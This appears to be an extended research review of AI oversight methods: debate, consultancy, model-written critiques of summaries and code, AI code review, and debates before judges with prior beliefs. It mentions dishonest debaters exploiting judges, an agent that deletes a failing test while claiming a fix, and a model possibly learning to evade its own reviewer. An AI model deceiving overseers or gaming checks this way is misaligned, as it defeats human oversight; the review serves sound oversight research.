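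Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then took turns. After each round the judge could ask questions and either stop or accept a small penalty to continue. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5 per cent of the story. Judges reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent in consultancy with assigned answers, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and people still judged, accuracy was 78 per cent with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy, which is no real difference.

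Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their debates might have helped when those of Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked exposure in the next round. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not skim the story, whereas the earlier judges could, and may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments.

The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects. It also changed the comparison. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a judge who had skimmed the story and read selected snippets, and who was already right about 70 per cent of the time. Judges who had never seen the story had little basis for choosing an answer, and in 91 per cent of their debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. Debate can therefore be far better than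 consultancy for a judge who can't see the story, yet add nothing for a judge who can.

In 25 per cent of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. This suggests that stopping after one round may be risky, but it doesn't give an error rate for single-turn debate, because Michael and colleagues do not report how many one-round debates ended in a right verdict. More often, in 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. More turns or a better debater might fix that.

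### Training models to argue once

In earlier attempts at debate at Anthropic, the models barely engaged with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) therefore reduced the debate to two opening statements. Two copies of Claude 2 each argued for a different answer without seeing the other's statement, and another model judged without seeing the story. Software checked every quotation against the text and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only the verified ones.

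During training, the winning argument received a reward equal to the judge's margin of confidence, and the losing argument received a penalty of the same size. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, by showing it the correct answers to about 1,600 questions. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 per cent before training to 77.7 per cent after 50 training steps. A blind judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67 per cent.

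One argument per side added about 6 points to the blind judge's accuracy at first and almost 11 by the end. It is unclear why the blind judge did so much better than chance. The wording of an answer may reveal whether it is correct, and some of the stories may have been in the models' original training data, a risk that Michael and colleagues had raised because the texts are freely available online.

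Most of the improvement seems to have come from the judge. The debaters became steadily better at winning, but their strength was not strongly related to the judge's accuracy. Since the judge was trained with an answer key, this is weak evidence for using debate where no key exists. In the first runs, when the judge was not yet being trained, debaters defending the wrong answer learned to win the judge over by writing that the right answer might seem correct at first glance, but that a closer look favoured their own. Training the judge alongside the debaters stopped this.

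One published debate shows how verified quotations can mislead. The question was where a character called Dan had taken his companion in a flying machine. The right answer was a prison and the wrong one a time machine factory. The argument for the factory used verified lines in which Dan looks up a firm called Time, Incorporated and points out a building. The best evidence for the prison was a line in which the machine passes through a barred door to a place where people "do time". The software had labelled that line unverified, as it also did with quotations that had harmless copying errors. A judge who followed the instructions would have discounted the decisive passage and trusted the misleading ones.

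In 2024 a group at New York University ran similar single-turn debates with versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The judge was a version of GPT-4 that they had trained on people's verdicts. They added a comparison called double consultancy, in which two consultants, each trained without an opponent to persuade the judge, argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads both arguments together. The judge sees the same format as in a single-turn debate, and the only difference is in how the models were trained.

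The judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants, and its accuracy rose in the same way as either became more skilful. The gain therefore came from reading a case for each side, and training the models against an opponent added no measurable benefit.

### Stronger debaters and extra rounds

More capable models produced much larger gains. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three-round debates in which the judge could not see the story. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to win. They tested model judges and 21 trained human judges.

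| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy with assigned answers | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5 per cent, so debate closed well over half of the gap between judging without the text and judging with it. More persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts.

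This advantage for truth may depend on the models, because developers had already trained them to be helpful and honest, which could make them poor liars. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Michael and colleagues had found a similar pattern when human judges questioned GPT-4 acting as a consultant. The judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. Human consultants were much better at lying, and fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time when they defended the wrong answer.

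The New York University group then added a second turn to its debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to win debates in front of a fixed GPT-4 Turbo judge. The trained debaters won 67 per cent of their debates against other versions of the model, compared with 31 per cent before this stage of training, and the judge became 4 points more accurate. Unlike Radhakrishnan, they obtained a gain from better debating alone. Training consultants in the same way produced no improvement.

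They also separated the possible reasons why debate beats an assigned consultant.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Speeches for both answers together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate, in which the second speech can reply to the first | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between consultancy and debate appear without any exchange between the two sides. The other two could come from rebuttal, or from the debaters having trained against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues also ran one-turn debates, where rebuttal is impossible, and the judge was just as accurate as with two turns. They found little sign that the debaters' criticisms of each other affected the verdict, even though the transcripts contained plenty of them.

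Khan and colleagues tested another explanation that Michael and colleagues had offered, interaction with the judge. Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were as accurate as those who read a finished transcript.

These results weaken the idea that debate worked in 2023 because the debates were longer and more conversational. In the experiments with model debaters, adding a second turn or letting the judge ask questions made no difference, and two opening statements were enough to improve on a blind judge. The remaining explanation on Michael and colleagues' list is that the judge could not see the story. Rebuttal might still be useful, since the debaters may have been bad at it. When people rated how well debaters responded to their opponents, on a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 averaged 1.6 and the human debaters only 2.5.

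### Debate or a search for evidence

If most of the benefit depends on hiding the story from the judge, debate may help mainly by supplying the missing text. Each debater quotes parts of the story, and software checks that the quotations are real. A judge who receives the right passage can answer the question without following any argument. On this reading, debate serves as a search tool, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether a critic can help a judge see through faulty reasoning.

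Several findings suggest that debate depends on good quotations. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, snippets raised accuracy but arguments did not. During training, Arnesen's debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had picked poor quotations. They also expected debate to fail without certified quotations, since a debater could then invent a story in which the wrong answer was true.

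But the amount of text that the judge receives cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8 per cent of the story and debaters only 3.5 per cent, yet judges were 10 points less accurate with consultants than with debaters. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has every reason to bring up a decisive passage that a consultant could leave out. Having two opposed searchers is therefore a real benefit of debate, although this benefit doesn't require the judge to weigh one chain of reasoning against another.

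*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which used the same type of debate to evolve persuasive strategies, is more favourable to hiding the story. It argues that a judge without the text must rely entirely on the quality of the arguments, so the outcome depends more on the debaters' reasoning skill. This is true of some questions. Michael and colleagues left out questions that careful readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle the answer, and their judges still reached 84 per cent accuracy. But the judge depends on the debaters for both quotations and reasoning, and the hidden-story experiments mostly do not vary one without the other.

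If the search explanation is right and debate helps mainly by supplying missing text, its advantage should shrink or vanish when the judge sees the whole problem. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared questions about a text hidden from the judge with problems in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, using judges that were weaker models than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random, but consultancy of this kind is a weak baseline.

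The comparison with a judge answering alone is more informative, and its results varied by type of task. Debate helped on the hidden-text questions, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge could see everything. Arnesen and colleagues report that the gains in reading comprehension did not carry over to other kinds of task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a related caution from the 2024 experiments, where Kenton and colleagues noted that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how far QuALITY can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

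The search explanation predicts this split, but the split is not a clean test of it, because story questions and logic problems differ in more than whether the judge can see the material. The judge may find the logic problems harder to follow, or the debaters may be worse at them. A better experiment would use the same questions, debaters and judges, and change only whether the judge has the text. The closest existing evidence is the pair of null results from 2022, in which the judges had limited access to the stories. Those experiments used different judges and human writers, so comparing them with the later work is also imprecise.

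Some evidence suggests that debate does more than help a judge search a text. Arnesen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller in which GPT-3.5 successfully judged debates between stronger GPT-4o models on multiple-choice knowledge questions, with no story to quote from. They treated it as a preliminary sign that debate can work outside reading comprehension.

Single-turn debate also makes it hard to judge claims about what a hidden text leaves out. A debater can quote the text to support a claim about what it says, but no quotation can show that it never mentions something. In the debate about the captured humans, the debater arguing for the right answer claimed that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and a judge without the story has no way to check this. If the claim were false, the opponent could refute it with one quotation, but only in a later turn,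 which the single-turn format does not have.

The answer-and-critique design solves this problem for the proposer's claims but not for the critic's. If the proposer wrongly claims that a contract contains no penalty clause, the critic can quote one. But if the critic wrongly claims that no clause supports the proposer's answer, the proposer can't reply, so the judge can catch the error only if the answer already quoted the clause. The judge should therefore distrust any criticism that depends on something being missing from the text.

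### Real tasks with long texts

The hidden-story setting resembles tasks in which a supervisor has too much material to read, the answer depends on a few passages, and software can confirm that a quotation is exact. Reviewing contracts and other long documents is the clearest example. If a proposer says a lease forbids subletting, a critic can quote the clause that permits it.

Long records of an AI agent's work are similar. An agent that spends hours on a programming job leaves a log of its commands and their results, which may be far longer than anyone will read. If the agent reports that it fixed a bug but actually deleted the failing test, a critic can quote the command that deleted it. But a certified quotation is weaker evidence here than in a story, because the log may contain false remarks by the agent, such as a claim that all the tests passed, and quotations of them would still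 be genuine. The supervisor would need the software to distinguish what the agent wrote from what the computer recorded, and would need to know that the agent could not edit the record.

Unlike the judges in most of these experiments, a real supervisor can usually open the document. With a text of 5,000 words, the supervisor is in the position of the judges in 2022, who gained from the snippets but not from the arguments, so a critic that marked the relevant passages might be enough. With a log of a million words, a 90-second skim would cover less than 0.05% of the text, and the supervisor is in nearly the same position as a judge who has no text. The case for debate in this domain therefore rests mainly on its use with documents much longer than those in the experiments. Khan and colleagues used texts of roughly 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and described larger bodies of evidence,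 such as the published literature on a scientific question, as an open problem.

The kind of question matters as much as the length. A critic can settle whether a lease permits subletting by quoting one clause, but not whether the lease as a whole favours the landlord, which might depend on fifty clauses that each look reasonable. Michael and colleagues, like Barnes and Christiano, worry that no short selection of evidence can convey expert intuition.

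In mathematics, software and scientific reasoning, the judge can often see the whole proof or program but cannot tell whether it is right. Certified quotations would add nothing, since the judge already has every line. Khan and colleagues expect other checkable evidence to take their place, such as simulations in mathematical debates or experimental data in physics. They also point out that a strong model may know things from its training that it can't cite or easily verify with any tool. Where the debaters' advantage comes from such knowledge, good results on stories hidden from the judge are a poor guide, and more relevant evidence comes from experiments in which a weaker judge sees the whole programming task or puzzle and receives a single critique.

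## Summaries and code reviewed by people with model-written critiques

A person reviewing a short summary or a small program can see all of it, so a critic can only point out something the person overlooked. OpenAI tested whether this helps in two experiments, one with summaries in 2022 and one with code in 2024. Both resemble the answer-and-critique design, but in most of the tests people listed flaws or compared critiques. They seldom had to give a verdict on the answer, and when they did, the critiques helped much less.

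### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One text was a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the summary should have mentioned the game. The models learned by imitating human-written examples and are far weaker than current models.

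In the main experiment, paid labellers read a summary, consulted the text as needed and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by the model, sorted by the model's prediction of how helpful each would be, and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others. The researchers had asked some of these people to hide a serious flaw in their summaries.

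Labellers who saw model-written critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 per cent for labellers working alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though they also found more serious ones. In an earlier trial, labellers found 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, so a critic limited to one objection would probably have helped less.

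Labellers might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether labellers had found the hidden flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid. Labellers found the flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent with critiques. The writers accepted 73 per cent of criticisms from unaided labellers and 71 per cent from labellers with critiques, so the critiques didn't make people noticeably less careful. But invalid criticisms increased along with valid ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

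Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped people choose between summaries, treating the combined opinion of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made individual choices significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques produced a small improvement that could have been chance, and the researchers dropped this design because showing an effect would have taken far more labelling.

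### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad but not say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to generate an answer, judge whether an answer has a flaw, and write a critique that shows the flaw to a person.

The paper compares the model's ability to generate, judge and critique on one scale by drawing two answers to the same question and keeping one. To measure generating, the answer is chosen at random. To measure judging, the answer that the model rated less likely to have a flaw is kept. To measure critiquing, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the milder critique is kept.

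Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers half of all questions correctly. Choosing at random between two of its answers gives a right answer 50 per cent of the time, and choosing perfectly gives one 75 per cent of the time, because a quarter of the pairs contain no right answer. If choosing by the model's ratings gives a right answer 70 per cent of the time and choosing by its critiques only 60 per cent, the model detects flaws that its critiques don't convey.

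Choosing summaries by critique was worse than choosing them by rating, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest of five models to the largest. Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault, but they also became better at detecting flaws.

Saunders and colleagues repeated the comparison on artificial tasks where a program could check both answers and critiques. In one task, the model had to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula held. Critiques did worse than ratings on this task, even though a critic only had to name one failed clause, which is short and easy to check. Critiques did better than ratings on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions. The researchers suspected this was because the program checked each critique against the truth, so the model could benefit from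 an objection it was unsure of. A human judge who can easily check objections would give the critic the same advantage.

This gap matters when choosing a domain for debate, because the judge hears only what the critic can put into words. For example, a model might recognise the style of a labeller who often makes mistakes and rate the summary low without finding a specific mistake in it. That knowledge helps to rank answers but would be useless in a debate. If training rewards answers that survive criticism, it will not penalise flaws that the critic detects but cannot explain. The problem is worse when a model can write a good answer but cannot explain what is wrong with a poorer one, because the reward then does not favour the good answer.

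Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that no human programmer knows about. People would label code containing it as safe, and a model trained on those labels would learn the same mistake. A critic could still point out the hole, and a programmer could then confirm it. Debate helps most with flaws like this one, which people miss on their own but recognise once someone points them out.

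Saunders and colleagues also simulated a simple single-turn debate. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and had the model write critiques of both. The model, rather than a person, rated how helpful each critique was, and the summary whose best critique it rated less helpful won. This method picked the honest summary less often than the model's direct rating of the summaries did. Its accuracy improved with more critiques but seemed to level off below that of the direct rating.

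Saunders and colleagues point out that the simulation is weak evidence against debate. A helpful critique can concern something trivial. For one summary about the American politician Mike Pompeo, all five of the model's critiques concerned the spelling of "principles", and the model scored the best of them 0.73 out of 1 for helpfulness. The direct ratings also came from a model that had learned from people whose mistakes were probably careless, and careless mistakes average out over many examples. Debate should help more when people make the same mistake consistently.

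### Planted and natural bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, published two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code, mostly short Python programs from ChatGPT's training data. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write the critiques. Contractors ranked several critiques of the same program, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly.

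In one example, ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT's review pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which anyone can confirm by trying a file in /safedir-old. The same review also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the request had not mentioned writing.

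For most of the training examples, a contractor added a subtle bug to a program, described it as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers also tested natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. These were easier for people to find, since an earlier reviewer had already noticed them.

Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. On planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to those of other contractors more than 80 per cent of the time, and the models caught substantially more of the bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8 per cent of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly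 because they made fewer comments, and also because some did not know the software libraries involved or because the bugs were hard.

The figure for natural bugs is probably the better guide to ordinary work. Planted bugs resemble the examples CriticGPT trained on, and it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare in those examples. Preferences between critiques are also an imprecise measure, because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed more when they had a known bug to look for.

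Another test came closer to measuring verdicts. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of them not code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer re-examined the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6 per cent of answers first rated flawless. Part of this difference comes from the critic choosing which answers got a second look, and part may come from the reviewer being persuaded by the critique.

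In the experiment closest to a debate, critiques made no significant difference to people's accuracy. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They saw a critique of each solution but could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues had sampled ChatGPT's answers many times to find problems that it could solve but that people struggled to judge, while the critic had only one attempt per solution. They suspected that this imbalance explained the result. The critic was also an early version, and current models can reason for much longer before they answer, so the result is better evidence about critics with far fewer resources than the proposer than about code in general.

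The gap between judging and critiquing looks smaller in code than in summaries. McAleese and colleagues trained models to rate whether a program contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still named the bug about 54 per cent of the time. Code gives a critic something definite to state, though McAleese and colleagues concluded that their rating models were a poor measure of what a model knows.

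### Catching more and inventing more

CriticGPT also reported many more nonexistent bugs than people did, but fewer than ChatGPT. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each program, scored each one, added a bonus for every passage it objected to, and chose the critique with the highest total. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and objects to two passages, and another scores 1.7 and objects to five. With a bonus of 0.05 per passage, the first has the higher total, 2.1 to 1.95. With a bonus of 0.2, the second does, 2.7 to 2.4. The researchers didn't know which bonus would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a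 model again for each one.

People can filter out some of the bugs that CriticGPT invents. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than critiques contractors wrote without help. Some false objections therefore got past reviewers who could see the whole program. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading an invented bug.

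### Code review in use

Since then, AI code review has become a commercial product. A developer submits a proposed change to a shared program, called a pull request, and an AI reviewer comments on it before the team adopts it. This is the closest large-scale equivalent of a single critique, but the judge is often the person who wrote the code and knows what it is meant to do, whereas in debate the judge usually knows less than the proposer.

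Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described the reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own code and offers to customers. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop reading a tool that wastes their time. They judge a comment worthwhile if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

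is greater than zero. Suppose a real bug costs 60 minutes if nobody catches it, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. Then a comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21 per cent chance of being right. But if a comment about style would save only five minutes, it is not worth making even when it is certainly right.

Trębacz and colleagues say that a reviewer used for training should catch as many errors as possible and may be over-sensitive, while one whose critiques people read needs to be much more selective. They therefore train the two separately, and warn that optimising code against a reviewer during training could make that reviewer less useful to people.

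The reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole code base and could run programs than when it saw only the proposed change. CriticGPT did not have that access and could not run programs.

The share of comments that developers accept varies greatly with how researchers count it.

| Comments | What counts as accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, all changes | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
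| OpenAI's reviewer, on changes by Codex, its coding agent | The author changed the code | 46% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on changes by people | The author changed the code | 53% |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex on public Python projects | A person marked the comment as resolved or said it was fixed | 71% |

The last row comes from an independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). It collected comments by three AI tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and counted 37,512 of 53,086 as useful. This measure is looser than OpenAI's because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. The paper also cites an earlier study in which developers left 60 to 70 per cent of AI comments unresolved.

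None of these shares gives a false-alarm rate, since an author may ignore a correct comment for lack of time or follow a wrong one that seems harmless. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that developers most often left a comment unresolved because the suggestion was wrong or because they had made the disputed choice on purpose. But only about 7 per cent of unresolved comments had received any reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

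Other independent work also suggests that no single acceptance figure is typical. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 tools and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Short comments that included a piece of code were more likely to lead to a change, and Cynthia and colleagues likewise found that a suggested code replacement was the strongest predictor of a developer acting on a comment. Specific objections are easier to check, but developers may also accept these comments because a suggested fix saves them work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that much of the research on code written by AI agents uses the same dataset but reaches opposite conclusions about acceptance, depending on which agents and projects each study includes.

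Acceptance also can't reveal bugs that both the reviewer and the developer missed. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on serious problems that people had already confirmed. It caught a large share of them even with a small fraction of the computing effort used to write the code. This supports the hope that a critic can find a flaw with less computation than a proposer needs to avoid it. But the test could not include bugs that nobody had noticed. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on code by Codex than on code by people when its computing effort was reduced.

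That last finding is a warning for debate, where the critic and the proposer may be the same model. Codex and its reviewer are the same model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to avoid its own checks. Their main evidence against this is that code authors act on the reviewer's comments at similar rates for both kinds of code, 46 and 53 per cent. But these rates count only the comments the reviewer makes, so they could stay close even if it missed more of the bugs in Codex's code.

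### Which conditions code and summaries meet

For many bugs, code clearly meets the first of the five conditions for single-turn debate, because a critic can state the flaw by giving an input that makes the program fail. It meets the third for the same reason if the judge can run the program. The contractors in the contest experiment couldn't, which may partly explain why critiques did not help them. Some flaws have no single failing input. For example, a badly organised program may still give the right result on every test. McAleese and colleagues also did not study bugs spread across many lines.

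The second condition, that the critic can find the flaw, holds for many bugs but not reliably. CriticGPT beat paid reviewers on short programs but could not help them on hard contest problems. The fourth condition, that false objections fail without a reply, holds when running the program settles the dispute. It is less reliable for complaints about design. For example, a critic may object that a function ignores empty files when the author intended that. A judge who doesn't know the author's intent can't reject the objection unless the author can reply, as in ordinary code review.

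The fifth condition, that some cases have known answers, is easy to meet for code because researchers can plant bugs and count how many the critic finds. But planted bugs differ from natural ones, so a good score on them can overstate how well a critic does in practice.

Summaries meet the conditions mainly when the error is factual. If a summary says that a company made a profit and the article reports a loss, the critic can quote the article. The critic can also prove that a summary omits something, because the judge can read the whole summary. It is harder to settle whether the omission matters, and much of the help that critiques gave in the 2022 experiment concerned missing content. Two labellers agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choices.

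Emphasis is even harder to judge with the help of a critique. Suppose a summary of a drug trial spends four sentences on the patients who recovered and half a sentence on the two who died. Every statement is true and nothing is missing. The critic can briefly object that the balance is wrong, but the judge cannot check that objection against anything in the article. A critic can make the same complaint about a fair summary, so the judge has to rely on their own sense of proportion, which the critic was supposed to help with.

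## Factual questions on which people already hold beliefs

On many factual questions, the judge already has a view about the answer, whereas a person reviewing a program or a summary usually starts without a view on whether it is right. A judge deciding whether cloth masks block viruses as well as surgical masks may have held an opinion since 2020. A judge with no opinion may still assume that a capable AI system knows the answer. Either way, the judge may be close to a verdict before reading any argument.

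Judges in the experiments with hidden stories began with no strong opinion, because the questions were about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories. Michael and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that debate might work differently on political, ethical or other ideologically charged questions. Three groups of researchers have since tested debate on people who do start with a belief. Only one group limited each side to a single argument, and it also let the judges question a model afterwards.

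### Judges who expect the AI to be right

The single-argument experiment is a preliminary study in *Confirmation bias*, which Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Here the belief was about the AI system, because the researchers told people it was usually but not always right.

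The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, participants got only 55 per cent right. They all recorded a first guess as a probability, and half of them then read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave a final probability. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

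Copying the model's answers would have scored 75 per cent. People who read no arguments ended at 69 per cent, significantly worse than copying. People who read both arguments ended at 73 per cent, not significantly different from copying. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy in the planned comparison.

Participants did much better on the questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38 per cent) answered it correctly. Since 71 per cent of all participants' answers were correct, they must have been right on about 82 per cent of the questions the model had also got right. They caught some of the model's mistakes, but they rejected its correct answers often enough that they were less accurate than the model overall.

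When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not. The researchers had not planned this test in advance, so it needs repeating. People who had read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer overall. The average shift would have taken someone who began at 50 per cent to about 74 per cent with the arguments and 83 per cent without them.

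The researchers had predicted that the arguments would help people spot the model's mistakes, widening the gap between how far they followed it when it was right and when it was wrong. They found no significant evidence of this, although the arguments did make people more cautious towards the model. People who had read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities at the end. Their Brier score (the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better) was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others. One possible reason is that two opposed arguments made people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. If so, the benefit of the arguments would shrink as models improve.

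The experiment also measured only the effect of adding arguments to a conversation. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had been right and the model's original answer wrong. In 20, GPT-3.5 had supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, neither of which a judge in a true single-turn debate could do.

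Recchia and colleagues suspected that deference also explained some earlier, more hopeful results. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered hard knowledge questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts, people who answered correctly took fewer turns on average (4.5) than people who answered wrongly (5.6), as one would expect if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not.

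In the group's main study, which did not involve debate, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. On average, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, and a critic in a debate would have to overcome that confidence.

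Several participants explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the answer and had taken this as support for it. Domain experts judged that only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it had got wrong would have led a layperson towards the right answer. A critic that states the objection outright would spare the judge the search for contradicting evidence, which is a reason to expect more from debate than from a list of things to check. Recchia and colleagues did not test this, or stronger methods such as debates with several turns. They wrote that they knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-authored, reports a separate study of a less structured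 format.

### Judges who have an opinion about the claim

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. They chose the subject because people hold strong, opposing views on it and experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the pandemic and half were sceptical of it.

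One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued that a claim was true, and another argued that it was false. Both could cite reference articles. The debate had three rounds, and the judge could question either side in each round. For comparison, the judges also took part in consultancies, in which a single AI argued for an assigned answer. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

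Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 per cent after). The difference was largest among judges with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1 per cent with debate and about 56 per cent with consultancy. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates. Sceptical judges improved with both methods and ended 4.7 points higher with debate, but that difference was not significant.

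These results are weaker evidence about overcoming false beliefs than they first appear. Before any debate, the sceptics were right on 62 per cent of the claims and the mainstream judges on 64 per cent, so a judge's general view of the pandemic hardly predicted mistakes about particular claims. Judges who were wrong and very sure of it are a better test. Only a third of them changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42 per cent with a consultant, although the difference could be chance.

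The consultant is also a weak opponent here, as in other experiments that assign its answer. From the detailed results one can work out that judges ended up right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37 per cent of the time when it defended a falsehood. If the consultant had chosen its own side and been right with probability p, and judges had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been

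37 + 47p per cent.

When p is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70 per cent that debate achieved, so a consultant that was right on three claims in four would have served these judges slightly better than debate did.

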